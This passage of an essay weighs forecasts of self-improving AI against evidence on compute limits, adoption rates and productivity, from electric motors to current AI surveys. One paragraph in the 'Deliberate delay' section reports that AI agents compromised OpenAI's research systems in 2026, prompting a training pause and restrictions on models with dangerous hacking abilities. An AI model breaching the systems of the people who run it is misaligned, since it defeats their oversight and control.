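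Models were assigned at random, so the two groups should differ little in skill. But this was a pilot with one task, scored by a program's running time, which is easy to measure. Most research questions have no such score, so an agent cannot tell as quickly whether a change has helped.

### Ramez Naam's objections

The science-fiction writer and technologist Ramez Naam has argued for years that self-improving AI will not lead to a runaway increase in intelligence. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, he observes that large companies are already more intelligent than any person and work on improving themselves. Intel used tens of thousands of people and huge numbers of processors to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. The result was Moore's law, with a roughly constant time between doublings.

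Naam also expected the first AI smarter than a person to be much less capable than the whole community that had built it, so it would contribute to that community's work rather than take control. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 days of agent work for every human workday weakens this point, because a company can run many copies of a model once it has trained one. But copies that share a blind spot will all miss the same mistakes.

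The Intel example shows that a feedback loop can exist without accelerating. In the model above, m was barely greater than 1 for Intel, and the company had to keep hiring. The example is weaker evidence about AI, because faster chips gave Intel better design tools but no additional engineers, whereas an AI that can do a researcher's whole job would add labour directly.

Naam's numerical example also depends on a questionable assumption. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor manages only a 19% improvement, and the gains shrink until the total levels off at a doubling. Each gain is the square root of the one before, so together they multiply intelligence by

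2^(½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 2.

This happens because a more intelligent AI has to solve a much harder design problem in a fixed time. If each AI builds on its predecessor's work and can take longer, progress need not level off. In the table's fading case, doublings continue, but more slowly.

In a newer argument, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares data from inside AI companies with forecasts of the "time horizon", the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a given success rate. For the best models on 1 September, an extrapolation from test scores gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times the central estimate from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the estimate from Google's (about nine minutes).

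The AI 2027 scenario was also far off by this measure. For the models that Naam compared, its original path gave horizons more than 110 times as long as those in the companies' data. This is strong evidence that results on clean test questions overstate how well agents do messy work.

The 80% standard makes the gap look especially large, though. Naam discusses the objection that some requests are impossible because a file is missing or the idea does not work. If one request in six is impossible, an agent must complete 96% of the others to reach 80%, even on very short tasks. OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of around two hours at 50% success.

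AI 2027 looks too early when judged by task length, but slightly late when judged by METR's estimate of the speed of research. Even apart from the difference between companies, both results can be right, because an agent that writes a test in minutes or spots a failed training run overnight saves a researcher time even if it can't finish a long project alone.

### Chips, power and time for experiments

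AI systems that are better at research would still need chips for their experiments, and they would have to run on the same chips. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink. New chip factories and power stations can take years to build.

How much automating AI research matters depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied data from four AI companies. They found that labour could easily replace computing power in one version of their analysis, but hardly at all in a second version that allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. If the second version is right, extra researchers add little until they get more computing power.

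Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks recent events count against the most pessimistic views about computing power as a limit on AI research. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he argues that if more AI labour has already doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, a shortage of computing power can't have been a tight limit on research. He still thinks it could become a serious limit later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs, so researchers could not discover them with a fixed supply of chips.

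AI companies were also buying many more chips during this period, which weakens Davidson's argument. OpenAI gives the same caveat about its record number of experiments per researcher in August. A clean test would need labour to rise while computing power stayed the same. Davidson's revised essay also makes its conclusion conditional on taking METR's report at face value.

Growth in computing power can sustain a loop that would otherwise fade. If total capacity grows about 2.5 times a year, the same rate as the quarterly additions that Epoch AI tracks, it doubles about every nine months. In the fading case above, the doublings would then get shorter until each took about three months. In that time, labour would double and computing power would rise by 28%, so research output would rise by a factor of √(2 × 1.28) = 1.6, exactly enough to offset the rising difficulty.

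That is very fast but steady growth, not an explosion. It would slow again if companies could no longer get enough chips, electricity or money. The supply of chips therefore affects both how soon automated research has large effects and how long those effects last.

Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many chips a company owns. According to gw, outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months. Suppose a company takes nine months to produce a new model, including three for the final training run. If AI makes everything else ten times as fast, the other six months shrink to 18 days and the whole cycle takes 3.6 months, which is 2.5 times as fast. Even if the other work took no time at all, the cycle would be only three times as fast.

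Automated researchers could partly get around this limit by finding methods that need less training or by learning more from small experiments. But a method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so a human or an AI eventually has to test it at large scale.

### Deliberate delay

AI companies could also slow down on purpose, which would make these forecasts run late. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Under one proposal, companies would stop at agreed levels of loss until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

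OpenAI has already tried a limited pause. In July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra models because they might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the workloads analysed, the computing power researchers used for Astra experiments fell by 59% in a week, but increased use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one family of models may therefore delay that family but slow AI research as a whole much less.

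## Why new technology spreads slowly: electricity, the cloud and AI

A technology can work well for decades before most people organise their work around it. Predictions of a universal cloud are about what people will use, so slow adoption is enough to make them late. Predictions of the singularity are mainly about what machines will be able to do, and slow adoption would delay only some versions of it.

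### Electric motors in factories

In the late 1980s economists were puzzled that companies had been buying computers for decades while productivity, the output they got from their labour and equipment, grew slowly. The economic historian Paul David replied in *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990) that electricity had once looked just as disappointing. London and New York had generating stations by 1881, according to HNN's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. Yet David pointed out that electric motors supplied only about 5% of the power that drove American factory machinery in 1899, and did not reach 50% until around 1920. Their share reached about 78% in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one, according to figures in Devine (1983).

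Most of the delay came from the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long steel shafts under the ceilings, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand close to a shaft, even where that was awkward for the work. Owners built several storeys to keep the shafts short. The engine had to turn every shaft even when only a few machines were running, and a repair to one shaft could stop a whole floor.

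The first factory owners to buy electric motors usually put one big motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel but little else. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a light single-storey building, and workers could switch off one machine without stopping the rest.

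But the new layout required a new factory. An owner with a sound building and a working steam engine would have lost money by scrapping them, so the layout spread as old plants wore out and growing industries built new ones. Engineers and architects also had to learn how to design such plants. In the 1920s annual productivity growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points higher than in the previous decade, and David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of the increase.

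American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, which supported David's view of computers, but it slowed again after about ten years. Some economists also doubted that electrification and computerisation had much in common, and David later published further evidence against their view. Even if he was right, two cases are too few to show how long the next technology will take.

### The productivity J-curve

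*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) turned the idea into a general model. A company that adopts a technology such as electricity or AI also has to write new procedures, retrain its staff and develop new products. These are valuable assets, much like machines, but accountants mostly don't record them. The company therefore seems less productive than it is while employees are building the assets, and more productive than it is later, when the assets help to produce goods. On a graph, the error dips and then rises over time, roughly like a letter J.

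Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 worth of goods a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing goods and reorganise the work around AI instead. The firm gives up $2 million of goods in total and gains new procedures worth the same amount. From the third year, everyone is back in production, and the procedures add $500,000 of goods a year.

| Year | Goods produced | Unrecorded assets built | Measured productivity per worker | Corrected productivity per worker |
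|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $10 million | None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| First and second | $9 million a year | $1 million a year | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| Third onwards | $10.5 million a year | None | $105,000 | $100,000 |

The corrected figure counts the procedures as output while the ten workers are building them. Afterwards it subtracts their contribution, as an economist would for a new machine. Without these corrections, measured productivity falls by 10% and then jumps by almost 17%. The extra goods are real, but they are only a return on the two years of work the firm invested in the procedures.

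For a whole economy, the error in productivity growth is

E = h × s × (g_I − g_K),

where E is the amount by which official figures understate growth, h is the unrecorded investment that goes with each recorded dollar, s is recorded investment as a share of output, g_I is the growth rate of that investment and g_K is the growth rate of the stock it has built up. Suppose h is 2, s is 1%, investment is growing by 40% a year and the stock by 20%. Official productivity growth is then too low by 2 × 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.4 percentage points a year. If s later reaches 3% while investment growth slows to 5% and the stock grows by 15%, official growth is too high by 0.6 points.

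Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected the American productivity figures for computer hardware and software, and found that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official level. They found that the effect of AI was still small but growing.

Their method infers unrecorded assets from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the method attributes much of the difference to things like training and procedures. During a bubble, it would overestimate those assets because investors' enthusiasm also raises share prices. The J-curve also can't show that AI will succeed, because a technology that fails produces the same early dip.

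### How fast firms are taking up AI

Firms are taking up AI faster than they took up the cloud. The two can be compared directly in Latvia, where one annual survey covers both. According to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *Uzņēmumos pieaug mākslīgā intelekta izmantošana* (2026), 18.5% of firms used AI in 2026, up from 12.2% a year earlier, while the share paying for cloud services rose from 44.1% to 50.1%. The gains are almost equal in percentage points, but AI started from a much lower share, so growth in the ratio of users to non-users is a fairer measure.

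In Finland, 55% of firms used AI in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points from a year earlier, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied, gives Census Bureau figures for the United States of 17.3% in November 2025 and 24.6% by early October 2026.

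| Technology | Period | Share at the start and end | Annual growth in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motors, share of US factory power | 1899–1929 | 5% to 78% | 15% |
| Paid cloud services, EU firms | 2014–2025 | 17.8% to 52.7% | 16% |
| Paid cloud services, Latvian firms | 2025–2026 | 44.1% to 50.1% | 27% |
| AI, Latvian firms | 2025–2026 | 12.2% to 18.5% | 63% |
| AI, US firms | 2025–2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | About 65% |
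| AI, Finnish firms | 2025–2026 | 38% to 55% | 99% |

The comparison is too favorable to AI. A single year of rapid growth may not last. Also, the figures for electric motors measure how much work the motors did, while the AI figures count any firm that uses AI, however little.

Small changes in a survey question can also change reported AI use more than a year of real growth does. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 3.7% of American firms told the Census Bureau in September 2023 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services. By late 2025 the figure was about 10%. The bureau then began asking about AI use in any business function, and the figure jumped to about 18%. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that a presidential order has since made the bureau replace "Artificial Intelligence" in the question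 with "Super Intelligence or SI", which may again make new figures hard to compare with earlier ones.

### Trying AI, using it weekly and reorganising around it

Payment records suggest that AI is even more common. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of American businesses using the payments company Ramp paid for AI in September 2026. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) uses the same data to state that more than half of all businesses paid for AI that month. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample, and the Census figure is less than half as high.

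Far fewer people use AI regularly than have tried it. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in late 2024 that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, the kind that produces text or pictures. Only 23% of workers had used it for their job in the previous week, and 9% used it every working day. These shares are probably higher now.

Even people who use AI regularly may not spend much time on it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. The executives reported that 69% of their firms used AI. More than two-thirds of them used it regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed during that time, it would save them 1.5 hours, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

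Reorganisation is even rarer. Nine in ten of the executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. In a European survey, 42% of small and medium-sized companies used AI or software that helps manage staff, but most described their use as limited and experimental, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Only 2% let the software make decisions entirely by itself.

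AI has hardly changed the number of employees either. Tabarrok reports that in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of American firms said AI had made no difference to how many people they employed, and the rest were split almost evenly between increases and cuts. Firms can reorganise work without changing their headcount, so headcount is only a rough measure of AI's effect. All the American and international surveys of AI's effects also predate the much stronger models of autumn 2026.

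### Matt Garman's case for a faster spread

Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud division, expects AI to transform companies much faster than the cloud did. He told Platformer in June 2026 that even slow-moving industries felt they had perhaps 20 months to prepare, rather than the 20 years they might once have had. He thinks the cloud is a main reason, because without it each company would have to install every new model in its own data centre and find the chips to run it. Cloud customers can use a new model as soon as their supplier offers it.

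That helps to explain why so many firms could try AI so soon. But the Latvian figures suggest that access to the cloud is not enough. Among large firms, 87.3% pay for cloud services and 62.9% use AI. Among small firms, the shares are 46.0% and 15.3%. So at most about 72% of the large cloud customers use AI, compared with at most a third of the small ones. Among firms that had considered AI but not adopted it, the most common obstacle in 2025 was a lack of expertise, cited by 63.2%, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia's *The use of paid cloud computing services is increasing in Latvian enterprises*.

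Garman's argument also fits poorly with his remark that the vast majority of workloads still run on companies' own premises. An employee can use a chatbot through a web browser, but an AI agent that handles insurance claims needs customer records, which many insurers still keep on old systems. The cloud therefore speeds up the first use of AI more than it speeds up reorganisation.

Garman has a strong commercial interest in a fast transition. Amazon plans to spend about $200 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, mostly for AI, and it needs customers to use them. His evidence included a show of hands in which around 90% of about 100 heads of corporate computing said they were seeing a good return from AI or expected one within a couple of months. This contrasts sharply with the executives who reported no effect on productivity, but Garman's question included returns that people only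 expected, and they were answering in front of a supplier. He also called these results only the first few percent of the transition.

In June 2024 Garman told staff that within 24 months most developers might no longer be writing code. Two years later he thought Amazon "probably didn't exactly hit it" but had come close, because most of its engineers had stopped writing individual lines by hand. The forecast did well, but programming is the work AI does best, and few companies have Amazon's technical staff, so an insurer or a hospital will probably take longer to adopt AI.

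### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, getting people to use the products, and changing organisations and laws to suit. AI companies can improve their methods every few months, but a hospital can change only as fast as its staff, budgets and regulators allow. Where mistakes are dangerous, somebody also has to show that a product is reliable in real use, which a high test score cannot establish.

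"AI as Normal Technology" responds to claims that people adopted AI faster than the personal computer. It argues that the number of users is a poor guide to how much has changed, because a computer cost thousands of dollars while anyone could open a chatbot for free. It reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that this use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The surveys since then fit this argument quite well, as many firms have started using AI within a few years but few have changed much. Change may still come faster than the comparison with electricity suggests. People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but an AI agent can itself write the software that connects it to an old system, draft the new procedures and teach employees to use them. A firm can also rent AI by the hour, without scrapping a building first. People will still have to decide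 who is responsible when the agent makes a mistake, and that can take years of negotiation or court cases.

New companies could also speed up adoption. Some of the growth after 1920 came from new plants, while older ones carried on as before. Similarly, a new insurer could organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from rivals that failed to change.

Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is weaker evidence about the singularity than about the economy. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply on an online forum, notes that they consider the usual concept of "superintelligent" AI incoherent, and that their account of how people and machines will divide work does not apply to such AI. Someone who expects superhuman AI can therefore accept everything they write about hospitals and insurers and still reject their timetable.

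### Growth and productivity so far

Building data centres has had a modest effect on the American economy. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one without the boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Suppliers abroad made about three-quarters of what the companies bought, so this spending had raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Rising share prices also encouraged people to spend more, which brought the total effect to about 0.6%.

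These estimates measure what companies and shareholders spend, and would be much the same even if the data centres turned out to be useless. Furman thinks AI has also begun to make the economy more productive, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that productivity, or output per hour, in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, about the average since 1947. Growth had picked up from the slow 2010s, but Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, attribute most of the pickup to causes that predate generative AI. These Federal Reserve economists still think large and lasting gains are likely later. If the J-curve applies, the official figures are too low now, but nobody can yet say by how much.

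There is some evidence of gains in Europe. In *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a study for an association of chambers of commerce, Colajanni (2026) found that labour productivity rose with AI adoption between 2021 and 2025, especially where firms used AI to recognise images or automate routine processes. Her method controls for lasting differences between the groups she compares, but it cannot rule out that businesses buy AI because they are already doing well. Yotzov and colleagues found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI.

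The executives in that international survey expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. That would be a welcome gain for an ordinary economy, but it is far below the explosive growth of 30% a year that Davidson considered.

### When slow adoption would delay a singularity

If an AI company automated its own research, the feedback loop could run inside a few laboratories. It would need chips, electricity and skilled staff, but hospitals and insurers would not have to change anything. AI companies are also unusually quick to adopt their own tools. OpenAI's researchers already used three days of agent work for every day of their own, while executives elsewhere averaged 1.5 hours of AI use a week. Good's ultraintelligent machine could therefore arrive while most firms were still experimenting, with little sign of it beforehand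 in national productivity figures.

If the loop needs many more chips, outside customers matter because somebody has to pay for the chips. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that five large technology companies will spend more than $800 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. This would, for the first time, exceed the cash their businesses generate, so they increasingly depend on lenders and outside investors. A one-gigawatt data-centre campus, which uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces, costs around $41 billion.

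Suppose a laboratory adds one gigawatt in the first year, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the fourth. The 15 gigawatts cost $615 billion at today's price. If an intelligence explosion takes one year, investors might pay the first $41 billion without seeing any customers. If it takes four years, they will want to see customers long before the end, and disappointing sales could stop the construction. Weak demand could help research for a while, because the laboratory could use the spare chips itself.

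Slow adoption would also hold back a feedback loop that depends on the physical economy. To improve chip production, rather than the software that runs on chips, AI has to change how chip factories, mines and power companies work. Like the owners of steam-powered factories in 1900, these businesses have expensive equipment that lasts for decades.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 depends partly on adoption. He expects people to merge with machines by then, so the forecast would be wrong if most people refused implants, even if superhuman AI arrived in 2030.
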